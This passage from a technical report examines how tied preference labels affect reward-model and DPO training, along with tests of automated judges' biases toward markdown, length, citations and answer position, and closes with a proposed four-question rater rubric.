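Five annotators who tried both tasks agreed more often on pass or fail than on comparisons (Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 against 0.35). On physical plausibility and deformity together, the reward model was right on 78.5% of videos like those in its training data, against 67.4% for the best earlier model, and on 80.1% of videos from other generators, against 71.6%. On fit to the prompt, it led by 24 points on videos like those in its training data and matched the best earlier model on the others. Lian and colleagues changed the labels, the loss and the model's architecture together, and the earlier models were trained on labels that followed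 other people's standards, so these gains can't be credited to the pass-or-fail verdicts alone.

A team with Arena-style votes could try something similar without collecting new labels. If voters press "both are bad" only when neither answer reaches their threshold, a decisive vote implies that the winner reached it. The team would label winners as passes and both answers in a "both are bad" pair as fails, but it wouldn't know whether losers passed. The passes and fails would need to come from about the same period, because voters' use of that button changes over time.

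## Training experiments that use ties to weaken irrelevant features

The tests of tie-aware losses mostly scored the trained model's answers or its agreement with new votes. Neither measure reliably reveals a model that has learned to favor long answers, because long answers also usually win in new votes from the same source. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem directly by training models on data where irrelevant features correlated with winning, then reversing the correlation in the test data. Models that had also trained on ties did much better on the reversed data.

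### How correct labels can teach an irrelevant feature

The theory in the paper treats an answer's score as a weighted sum of features, and training sets the weights. Some features make up the answer's quality. The others, such as length, are irrelevant, meaning that changing them while quality stays the same would not change what raters prefer. If margins stay well below 1, a straight line approximates the Bradley–Terry curve, and there is an explicit formula for the weights that training reaches with unlimited data. With one quality feature and length as the only irrelevant feature, the weight on length is

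w = (2/β) × (V_q s − K q) / (V_q V_s − K²)

Here q and s are the winner's average lead over the loser in quality and in length. V_q and V_s are the average squared differences in quality and in length, K is the average product of the two differences, and β is the constant from DPO. Moya and colleagues prove that w is nonzero whenever s or K is nonzero, unless the two terms in the numerator cancel.

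They therefore name two causes, mean bias and leakage. Mean bias occurs when winners are longer than losers on average (s is not zero). Leakage occurs when differences in length correlate with differences in quality (K is not zero), so some of the weight meant for quality ends up on length. The table sets β, V_q and V_s to 1.

| Winner's average lead in quality, q | Winner's average lead in length, s | Link between the two, K | Weight on length |
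|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the second row, the model learns to penalize length. Longer answers tend to be better there, so winners should be longer than losers. Since they aren't, the model fits the data by counting length against an answer.

The third row shows the exact cancellation, an important exception. It occurs when raters judge only quality, length rises in proportion to quality apart from random variation, and the model measures quality without error. Length then predicts the winner but adds no information beyond quality. Training on unlimited, correctly labeled data therefore does not always lead the model to put weight on an irrelevant feature.

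Real models measure quality with some error, though. If such errors raised V_q from 1 to 1.5, the weight on length in the third row would be 0.08 instead of zero. Stopping training early can also leave weight on length, because each weight initially grows in proportion to the winner's average lead on that feature. In the third row, length starts out gaining weight half as fast as quality. In one simulation, where the raters judged only quality, the irrelevant weights overshot and were still above the formula's prediction after 15,000 steps.

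More labels from the same source reduce the random error in the weight w but don't move w closer to zero. The weight does little harm as long as the link between length and winning stays the same, but it becomes a problem when that link changes, for instance when users start asking questions that are best answered briefly.

### What a tie does to the margin

If a reward model adds half a point for every 100 words, it scores an answer about cooked rice 2 points above an equally good answer that is 400 words shorter. This margin comes entirely from length, and the quality features contribute nothing to it. Suppose the pair is then given two labels, one naming the longer answer as the winner and one naming the shorter. On average this is the same as a half label, so the loss is lowest at a margin of 0. At a margin of 2, the label for the longer answer pushes the margin up by only 0.12, while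 the label for the shorter answer pushes it down by 0.88. Training can only reduce the margin by lowering the bonus for length.

In a method they call tie training, Moya and colleagues pick the winner of each tie at random, with equal probability, and add the pair to the training data like any other instead of storing a half label. This works with unmodified DPO software.

The effect depends on how many ties there are and on how much their answers differ. If α is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, the paper proves that ties shrink the irrelevant weights to at most this fraction of their former size:

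α / (α + (1 − α) r)

The ratio r is the average squared difference in irrelevant features within tied pairs, divided by the same average within ordinary pairs. With r = 5, that average is five times as large in the ties.

| Share of ties in the data | Remaining weight, r = 1 | Remaining weight, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 30% | 70% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |

The proof assumes that the irrelevant features all vary equally and independently, and that adding ties does not strengthen the pull of the ordinary pairs toward irrelevant features. In simulations with five quality features and five irrelevant ones, the measured weights closely followed the curve for r = 5. The quality weights had also absorbed some error from the irrelevant features, and adding enough ties removed about four-fifths of it.

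### Results with neural networks and a small language model

Inside a neural network, quality and irrelevant features are mixed together. To imitate this, Moya and colleagues passed simulated features through a fixed random network and trained a reward model on the output. On test pairs that reversed the correlation between quality and the irrelevant features, a model trained without ties was right about 25% of the time. This was below chance because the model mostly followed the irrelevant features, which now pointed to the worse option. Accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, accuracy rose to about 70%, with no loss on ordinary test pairs. Ties made little visible difference in the smallest training sets, where random error was still the larger problem.

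In the language-model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, learned to recommend one of two invented hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, including building age, lobby size and street number, were irrelevant but correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the true value in the training data.

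The researchers trained the model on 5,000 ordinary pairs plus enough ties to make up 30% of the data. The two hotels in a tie had nearly equal value. In an informative tie, one hotel, chosen at random, got the most attractive irrelevant details and the other got the least attractive. In an uninformative tie, each hotel got irrelevant details that matched its value, so the two looked alike. Some runs mixed both kinds. The table shows the share of test pairs on which the model chose the better hotel.

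| Ties in the training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| All uninformative | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| 10% informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| 25% informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| All informative | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

With informative ties, accuracy on the reversed test rose by more than 22 points without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs. In the middle column, where the irrelevant details are random, all four kinds of data with ties scored only 82% to 84%, well below their scores on the ordinary test, so some reliance on those details probably remained. The reversed test can miss a small reliance because, when the correlation is reversed, two hotels with very different details also have very different true values, and a small weight on the details rarely outweighs that gap.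 When the details are random, the same weight can decide a close pair.

The first ties improved accuracy the most. In a separate set of runs with five random seeds, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% without ties to 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data and 86.4% when they made up half.

The models trained with ties also saw more pairs in total, which could have helped on its own. However, extra ordinary pairs did not improve the neural network's results, and informative ties beat the same number of uninformative ones by ten points on the reversed test. Some of the gain could still come from the additional data, because no hotel run used extra ordinary pairs in place of the ties.

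### Choosing the ties that help most

Moya and some of the same colleagues then asked whether a few well-chosen ties could work as well as many. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model on ordinary pairs alone and uses it to score a pool of ties. It then adds the best-scoring ties to the ordinary pairs and trains a new model from scratch.

A tie with a large margin affects training strongly, but not always for the better. Suppose longer answers usually have more headings, and the model rewards length but partly offsets this with a penalty for headings. A tie between two answers of the same length, one with headings and one without, would train away the penalty. Nothing would then offset the bonus for length, and the model would rely more on irrelevant features overall.

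Predicting each tie's effect exactly requires knowing which features are irrelevant and how all the weights respond to one another. The paper therefore proposes ranking ties by the size of the margin alone, which needs only the model's scores for the two answers. If the differences within ties follow a bell curve with the same pattern as in ordinary pairs, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

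m × tanh(m/2)

By this formula, a tie with a margin of 4 should help about eight times as much as one with a margin of 1. A tie with a large margin has a stronger effect on training. It also suggests that the two answers differ in the features the model wrongly relies on, since only those features could have produced the margin.

The experiments compared this rule with choosing ties at random. They used a new version of the hotel task and a task with real text, in which the model had to prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one. The researchers inserted small blue diamond emojis into the answers, and in training the safe answer usually had more of them. Each tie paired a safe answer with its diamonds and the same answer without them.

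| Task | Ties chosen by margin | Random ties needed for the same accuracy on reversed data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | about 300 |
| Neural network | 500 | more than 1,500 |
| Hotels, Llama-3.2-1B | 300 | more than 750 |
| Emojis, Llama-3.2-1B | 500 | more than 750 |

On the hotel task, training with 500 ties chosen by margin gave 92.1% accuracy on reversed data, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties and 30.5% for no ties. On the emoji task, 500 ties chosen by margin gave 68.4% and 500 random ties gave 59.3%. A method that estimated each tie's effect needed more computation, but did about as well as choosing by margin on the hotel task and worse on the emoji task. Choosing by margin also did better in a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B.

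Training with all 2,000 ties left accuracy on ordinary data unchanged at about 98% for hotels, but lowered it from 96.1% to 92.6% for emojis. Some loss is to be expected, since the diamonds do predict the winner in that data and a model that ignores them loses useful information. A team that tests its model only on held-out pairs from the same source could therefore mistake the improvement for damage.

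The effect of the ties also depended on when they entered training. In some runs, *Selective Tie Learning* added the hotel ties in a second round, after the model had trained on the ordinary pairs. With the full pool of ties, this model's accuracy on reversed data was 80.2%, compared with 95.3% for a new model trained on everything together. Its margins on equal hotels were also larger than before it saw any ties. But with small numbers of ties, the second round gave better accuracy on reversed data than training a new model on everything together.

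These savings are in training time, not annotation, because the researchers made the ties by editing answers. When people mark the ties, a large margin may mean that the model relies on something irrelevant, but it may also mean that the rater missed a real difference, a risk the experiments could not show. If a rater marked the lithium pair as a tie, choosing by margin could select it early because the model rightly favors the warning. A qualified second rater should check the ties with the largest margins before a team trains on them.

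### Who flips the coin

When one answer is both better and longer than the other, a label preferring it is consistent with both a model that rewards quality and a model that rewards length. A tie between answers of different lengths is consistent only with the model that rewards quality. Many developers discard such ties, losing evidence that pairs with a preferred answer may not provide.

Tie training picks the winner of each tied pair at random, so a form without a tie button would supply much the same labels if raters also settled ties at random. But if a rater habitually settles ties by picking the longer answer 80% of the time, the best margin for the rice pair moves from 0 to 1.4. The pair then supports a bonus for length, when it could have lowered the weight on length. When a rater can mark a tie instead, a computer picks the winner at random and the rater's habit doesn't affect the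 label.

A developer could instead ask raters to compare the answers more closely and pick the slightly better one, as the NVIDIA team did for HelpSteer2-Preference. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) argue in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that this takes more work, and that irrelevant features are most likely to sway raters when the answers are nearly equal.

Another approach is to label pairs against a known bias. NVIDIA, for example, used a rule that favored the shorter of two tied answers. These labels lower the bonus for length faster than ties do, but they keep lowering it past zero and can turn it into a penalty. They also work only for features the developer has thought of, while ties can weaken any irrelevant feature on which the two answers differ.

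### Objections

People also judge whether two answers are equal, so tie labels can carry their biases. Suppose 400 extra words impress raters as much as 0.4 points of quality. They will then call two answers equal when one is 400 words longer and 0.4 points worse. The model scores such a pair equally when it gives 400 extra words a bonus of 0.4, so tie training would lower the bonus of 2 in the rice example to 0.4 and no further. The method can remove reliance on length that the raters don't share, but not the raters' own bias.

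The bias may be smaller when raters have more time or better sources, so carefully judged ties could still correct what a model learned from hasty labels. Moya and colleagues also found that ties need not be exact. Their method still worked in one simulation where tied answers differed slightly in quality, with a variance one-fiftieth that of their irrelevant features. But those quality differences were random, and the simulation did not cover a shared bias, which makes raters all lean the same way.

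The tests were small and artificial, using language models with one to four billion parameters and irrelevant features that the researchers planted. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) cites findings that reward models also exploit long answers, an agreeable tone and flattery, but no experiment has tested whether ties marked by human raters reduce this. Many such ties may be uninformative, because people often call two answers equal when they are nearly the same. A small share of informative ties may still help. In the runs on invented hotel data where only one tie in ten was informative, accuracy on reversed data was 81.7%, about halfway between the results for all-uninformative and all-informative ties.

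The theory assumes a linear model and small margins, and trained language models often have larger margins than it allows. The experiments with neural networks and language models suggest that the mechanism still works when these assumptions don't hold, but a team can't use the formulas to calculate how many ties it needs.

The theory also assumes that the two answers in a tie have the same quality features, not just the same overall quality. An answer that is more accurate but less clear than another could tie with it, and balanced labels on that pair would also affect the weights on accuracy and clarity. *Selective Tie Learning* raises the same issue about RRM, a 2025 method that takes two answers written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. RRM can produce ties without raters or a list of irrelevant features, but the two answers generally differ in content, so the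 proof that ties act only on irrelevant features doesn't apply.

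## Automated judges and reward models tested on equal pairs

When a person calls two different answers a tie, the label is hard to check because nobody can look up whether the answers are equally good. For automated judges, researchers can build pairs for which a tie is the right label. They take one answer, change only its layout or padding, and ask the judge to compare the two versions, much like the tests in which people tasted two samples from the same bag. These tests matter for label quality because language models now write many of the labels that developers train on, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback.

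### The same content in different wrapping

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers and asked them to reply A, B or tie. The intended reply for most of the 375 pairs was a tie. Some pairs contained the same text twice. Others matched a markdown answer with the same content in plain prose, or an answer with a padded version about 2.8 times as long.

The bias score below is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the markdown or longer version minus the share in which it picked the other version. A judge that called every pair a tie would score zero.

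| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 means that it picked the markdown version in at least 76% of the pairs and chose a tie in at most 24%. Giving a judge a tie option therefore does not ensure that it will use it.

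A low score is harder to interpret because picks in opposite directions cancel out. On a sample of 30 markdown pairs, GPT-4o preferred the markdown version 53% of the time, so its score of +0.10 apparently comes more from choosing plain prose nearly as often than from ties.

Two people judged the same 30 pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while the other four judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik takes the gap as evidence of bias. The 57% also suggests that the pairs weren't quite equal to a human reader, since a list can be easier to follow than a paragraph. The length pairs have a similar weakness, because padding makes an answer worse by many standards, including NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference. Claude's slight preference for the shorter version may therefore not be an error. Soumik also included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was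 cut off partway, and all five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of those.

Newer judges similarly favor answers that show signs of evidence. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) took 200 answers to questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts. They made a second version of each answer by adding source titles, citation markers and similar features, but no new facts. GPT-5.5 picked the version with citations in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%, although all three could reply "tie".

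Zhao and colleagues also tested versions with only some of the additions, and the effect was strongest with the full display or with source labels alone. They also tested a version that matched only the added length, and length did not account for the effect. When the judges explained their choices, they often described the cited answer as better supported or easier to verify.

A tie is the right label for these pairs only if the judge's task is to compare the content. Source titles arguably help a reader who wants to check an answer, and Zhao and colleagues accept that citations count when traceability is one of the rubric's criteria.

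### Prompts that restore ties and erase differences

One possible remedy is to tell the judge to ignore citations. Zhao and colleagues tried five increasingly strict prompts, from a plain request for the better answer to one that required ties. On the equal pairs, the stricter prompts changed picks of the cited answer to ties, as intended.

The researchers then ran the same prompts on 100 pairs with a real difference. Both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the cited answer omitted or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators independently preferred the complete, uncited answer in 91 of the 100 pairs.

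With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude picked the complete answer every time. With a prompt that told the judge to put correctness first, Claude picked it in 71.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 79.0%, and both called all the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, the figures were 11% for Claude, 15% for DeepSeek and 2% for GPT-5.5. These low figures aren't surprising, because that prompt demands ties. The correctness-first prompt is better evidence because teams give judges instructions like it.

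The new ties were not concentrated on the closest pairs either. Under the correctness-first prompt, Claude gave ties on 42 of the 100 pairs, including only about five of the nine that people had called ties. A random choice of 42 pairs would have included about four of those nine.

A team that tests its judge only on obvious errors could easily miss this loss. When one answer was correct and the other plainly wrong, the judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time under the stricter prompts. The problem also appeared in a separate set of 50 financial questions, where DeepSeek picked the better answer in only 46% of comparisons under the correctness-first prompt.

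With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version in 85.8% of the equal pairs. In another set of 100 pairs, where the cited answer was slightly less specific and people nearly always called the two a tie, it chose the cited answer 50.5% of the time. It never chose the cited answer when that answer had a real gap in its evidence. We would expect this pattern if citations broke ties, as length did in the theoretical example of raters who pick the longer answer when they see no difference. A rule against citations corrects judgments of close pairs, but these prompts also weakened judgments that the citations had not distorted.

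Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost judgments by splitting the work into two calls. The first call rewrites each answer as a record that leaves out citations, keeps the conclusion and reasoning, and lists any missing support. The second compares the records. On the pairs with a real difference, the three judges then picked the better answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons, at more than five times the price of a single call. Because the record lists missing support, the first call may already do much of the judging.

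### Scores with too few steps

Many developers have the judge score answers separately instead of comparing them, and count equal scores as a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied how this affects best-of-n selection, in which a system generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

The judge, GPT-5, could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Across 5,000 prompts with four answers each, it gave equal scores to 66.5% of answer pairs. Only 16.1% of pairs were equal in the scores Landesberg used as the reference.

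When answers tie for the top score, the system has to pick one at random. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the average quality of the pick is about 0.74, and the system usually misses the clearly better answer. In the experiment, using the judge's scores found the best answer in 31.6% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing.

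Landesberg then showed the same judge both answers at once and asked for A, B or tie. Both methods judged the same 7,000 pairs.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when the judge named a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of the possible gain over a random pick | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of the pairs with equal separate scores, or about seven-eighths, one side was better according to the reference. When the judge compared these pairs directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for small differences in quality to 94.1% for large ones. In most of the ties, then, the judge could detect a difference that its separate scores did not show.

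But the direct comparison also named winners where it probably shouldn't have. In about 520 pairs, both the judge's scores and the reference scores were equal. The direct comparison produced only about 270 ties, and nearly 80 of those were in pairs where the reference scores differed, so it must have named a winner in at least 60% of the pairs that were equal by both sets of scores. Some of those winners may have been deserved, since the reference scores are only a proxy for quality, as Landesberg notes, but a judge that hardly ever declares a tie can't be good at detecting them.

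Comparing answers directly is not always better than scoring them separately. In a stricter test where the judge compared every pair among four answers, direct comparison did worse, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small pilot with GPT-5.

Adjusting the scores using length can also remove ties. Across five judges, an adjustment that included length raised the share of the possible gain by 2.6 points on average. But it lowered accuracy on pairs with a named winner by 3.7 points, because the added information broke ties in ways that had little to do with quality.

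### Verdicts that cancel when the order changes

Developers often ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, to guard against a preference for one position. In Soumik's version, a verdict stands if both calls agree. If they disagree, the system records a tie, even if neither call returned "tie".

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examined ties of this sort using four calls per pair, with two wordings of the instructions and both answer orders for each wording. A pair counted as a tie when each answer got two votes. Each pair had a known better answer, so none of these ties reflected true equality.

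In one example of how order alone can produce ties, a judge picks the right answer 60% of the time on average, and a verdict requires at least three of the four votes.

| Chance of picking the right answer | Right verdict | Two-to-two tie | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in either position | 47.5% | 34.6% | 17.9% |
| 100% when it comes first, 20% when it comes second | 36% | 64% | 0% |

The average is the same in both rows, but the effect of order nearly doubles the number of ties. It also removes the wrong verdicts, so a team that looked only at errors might think the judge had improved.

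Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a similar effect in the experiment by Feng and colleagues. Qwen3.6-27B produced two-to-two ties on 19% of the votes at the normal setting and 39% at zero, where the output is nearly fixed. In 905 of the 929 ties at zero, all four calls had chosen whichever answer came first. The rate for Gemma4-31B, the other model tested this way, hardly changed, going from 6.9% to 7.8%.

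A lower temperature can have this effect because it makes the judge follow its position bias more consistently. If a judge has no preference between two answers but picks the first one it reads 70% of the time, four calls, two in each order, split evenly in 42% of cases. If it always picks the first one, they split evenly every time.

An order tie is a sign that the judge's own preference is weak. For Qwen, ties rose by 37 points on pairs where the judge had shown little or no preference for the right answer at the normal temperature, but by only 0.7 points where it had clearly preferred the right answer. An order tie isn't evidence that the answers are equal, so t = 0.5 would be the wrong target.

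How a team counts these ties can change its conclusion about the judge. On the same votes, lowering the temperature cut Qwen's accuracy by 1.9 points if a tie counted as a failure to find the right answer, but raised it by 8.0 points if a coin toss settled each tie. The gap between these two changes is clearly different from zero, though neither change is on its own.

Soumik found almost no position bias in any of the five judges, with scores of at most 0.04, but tested them on pairs of identical texts, which a model can easily recognize as equal. Feng and colleagues tested other models on answers that differed, so the two findings are compatible. Swapping the order may still help. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 points, though the gain was no longer significant after Soumik corrected for the number of tests.

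A tie from an automated judge can thus have three quite different origins.

| Kind of tie | What produces it | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| True equality | The answers are equally good on everything the rubric counts | The judge replies "tie" to a direct comparison in both orders |
| Coarse scale | The scores have too few steps, or the prompt excludes the quality on which the answers differ | A direct comparison or a fuller rubric yields the same winner in both orders |
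| Order effect | The judge favors a position, and the two orders cancel | The separate verdicts name opposite winners |

None of these checks is conclusive. A judge biased toward citations will pick the same winner in both orders even when the content is equal, and an overly strict prompt can produce ties in both orders where people see a difference. A team can measure both errors only by including some pairs known to be equal and some known to differ moderately. It also has to keep the separate verdicts, because a file that records only "tie" doesn't show which of the three kinds of tie occurred.

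### Several correct answers in RewardBench 2

Reward models need a different test because they score each answer to many decimal places. Two answers almost never get exactly the same score, so a tie has to show up as a small margin. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test for this. On most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, but the Ties subset contains 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

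The score for this subset combines two requirements. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 4.0, green 3.4, violet 2.0 and brown 1.5. Brown, the only wrong answer, scores lowest, so the model meets the first requirement. It fails the second because red leads violet by 2.0, while violet leads brown by only 0.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores predict that a rater would prefer red to violet 88% of the time and violet to brown only 62% of the time. Training a language model on these scores would reward always saying "red" more than avoiding a wrong answer.

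Malik and colleagues published results for more than 20 leading models, which scored from 67.2 to 90.6 on the subset. The table shows some of these results. The automated judges are language models prompted to rate or pick answers.

| Model | Type | Ties | Average over all six subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | automated judge | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | reward model | 88.3 | 76.1 |
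| Claude Opus 4 | automated judge | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | automated judge | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | reward model | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | reward model | 67.7 | 74.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | automated judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The model with the best average ranks only in the middle on ties, so a model that is good at finding the best answer won't necessarily give similar scores to equally good ones. Size seems to help, since the larger model in both the RM-RB2 and Skywork families scores 12 to 14 points higher on ties than the smaller one.

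Malik and colleagues trained the two RM-RB2 models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so a score of 88.3 is possible without a tie formula. This is consistent with the finding that, in MultiPref, ordinary reward models gave smaller margins to pairs that raters agreed were ties, but not to pairs on which raters disagreed.

The second requirement only compares two gaps and doesn't limit the size of either. If the correct answers score between 3 and 6 and the best wrong answer scores −1, the model passes, because the gap of 4 between the lowest correct answer and the best wrong one is larger than the gap of 3 among the correct answers. The model would still predict that raters prefer the highest-scoring correct color to the lowest-scoring one 95% of the time. The prompts also have short lists of plainly correct answers, so a model that does well on them might not recognize a tie between two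 long pieces of advice.

These scores date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. Answers tied exactly in only about 2% of the results there, compared with two-thirds of the pairs in Landesberg's test of GPT-5. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's Ties subset because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation setting, so the paper's average isn't comparable with the ones above.

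### When more than one rating is reasonable

The rainbow test has a fixed answer key, but developers usually choose an automated judge by checking how often it agrees with people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this check can favor the wrong judge when people had to pick a single rating. A rater may find more than one rating reasonable, for instance because the instructions are ambiguous. Forced choice records only one of them, and people and models can differ in which one they pick.

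Guerdan and colleagues call the full set of ratings that a rater finds reasonable a response set. With two options, A and B, the possible sets are only A, only B, or both. An earlier draft of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), uses a matrix to describe how these sets lead to forced answers. Each column is a response set, each row is a forced answer, and each entry is the probability that a rater with that set gives that answer.

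| Forced answer | Only A is reasonable | Only B is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | f |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − f |

Raters who accept only one option pick it. Those who accept both pick A with probability f, so

share choosing A = share with only A + f × share with both

The number f is another name for the tie-breaking habit in the theoretical examples. This example leaves out the draft's second matrix, which is for careless mistakes.

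Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a team must choose between two judges, X and Y.

| | Only A | Only B | Both | f | Forced choices for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.5 | 55% |
| Judge X | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.9 | 75% |
| Judge Y | 55% | 45% | 0% | – | 55% |

On forced choices, Judge Y matches the raters perfectly and Judge X is off by 20 points. But Judge X has the same response sets as the raters and differs only in how it breaks ties. If the team wants to keep every answer that at least half of people find reasonable, it should keep B, which 70% of the raters accept. The team would keep B if it used Judge X, which also gives 70%, but would discard it if it used Judge Y, which gives 45%.

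The forced answers can't show this because many combinations of response sets and habits produce the same 55%. Judge Y's row could also describe a population split between people who accept only A and people who accept only B. Collecting response sets would distinguish that population from one where half the people accept either answer.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the researchers' response-set method, though in some tasks both methods can pick the same judge.

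According to the draft, the tasks included rating relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The researchers measured how well the ratings served practical uses, such as filtering out unacceptable answers or estimating how common they are. They asked the models for both forced choices and response sets, and found that the models broke ties differently. On the fluency of summaries, for example, judges that picked the negative rating also marked the positive one as reasonable between about 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

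The human side of the comparison is less certain because the existing datasets had only forced choices from people. The researchers therefore assumed a range of values for how often a rater would also have accepted the other option, and the loss grew as that value rose. The experiments show that the problem can be serious under plausible assumptions, but they don't measure how people fill out response sets. The model also assumes that all raters break ties the same way on a given item. And since the examples in the draft mostly rate one answer at a time, the 31% may not carry over to preference labels on pairs.

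Collecting response sets for every item would take raters more effort, but in the draft's experiments, a sample of 100 ratings in both formats was enough to estimate the matrix. The estimate led to nearly as good a choice of judge as knowing the matrix exactly. If a team can still change the form, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined tie option for comparisons. Each of the three response sets then has its own button, and no rater has to break a tie. This works only if the instructions define a tie as "both choices are reasonable". A rater who thinks A is slightly better but could accept a vote for B would press "tie" under that definition, but "A" if ties were reserved for answers of equal quality.

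## How to write and run a rubric with these options

Raters can apply a definition of a tie only if someone has written one for them. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 recent papers in which people judged long texts written by language models. Only about half reported any guidelines for the raters, even though the review counted brief descriptions. Some of the others may have had guidelines but not published them.

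The rubric below replaces a single list of buttons with four short questions. No experiment has tested the four together, so the tables show how well each part is supported. "Direct" means somebody has measured the effect on people doing a similar task. "Inference" means the advice follows from theory or other kinds of evidence.

### Four questions in a fixed order

| Question | Wording for the rater | Replies | Support |
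|---|---|---|---|
| Can you check? | "Using what you know and what you can look up in the time allowed, could you defend a judgment of these answers?" | Yes; no, I lack the knowledge; no, I lack the time or a source; no, the request is unclear | Direct for surveys, inference for long answers |
| Is each acceptable? | "Take each answer by itself. Would it serve the person who asked, without misleading them about anything that matters?" | Yes or no for A; yes or no for B | Direct that separate questions change labels, inference that they improve them |
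| Which is better? | "Which answer would serve that person better? Choose 'about equal' only if you have read both and can't give a reason for preferring one, or if their strengths cancel out." | A; B; about equal | Inference |
| How strongly? | "Is it slightly better or clearly better?" | Slightly; clearly | Direct |

A "no" to the first question ends the form, and the last question appears only after the rater has named a winner. The rater always adds a one-sentence reason. A rater who abstains should state what is missing, for example "I would need a pharmacist" or "the article is behind a paywall", so that the team knows where to send the pair.

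The definition of "about equal" follows *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a study of how well text models describe images. Its guidelines allow a tie only when raters can't find a stable winner they could explain, and warn against using a tie to express uncertainty. The reason should also record whether the answers matched or their strengths canceled out, since training on ties assumes they matched.

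The guidelines that Wang and colleagues released with *HelpSteer3-Preference* use nearly this order. Raters first flag tasks they should not judge, then score each response, then compare the two and justify the choice in 10 to 50 words. One flag covers requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the question about lithium and ibuprofen would have been removed from the dataset unrated. The rubric in this report sends such a pair to an expert instead.

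The best evidence that separate questions matter is in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023). They randomly assigned 917 raters to one of five forms and had them label the same 3,000 tweets. One form listed "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on a single screen, and raters could tick both of the first two. The other four had separate questions for hate speech and offensive language. Raters marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive with the list and 54.4% to 59.0% with the separate questions. Classifiers trained on the list's labels were also slightly worse at recognizing offensive language (balanced accuracy of 77.2%, against 79.2% to 80.2%), but about average on hate speech.

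Nobody knows the true share of offensive tweets, so the experiment can't show that the list gave wrong labels. But the result fits an explanation from survey research, cited in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), that people reading a list tend to take the first plausible option and give the rest little thought.

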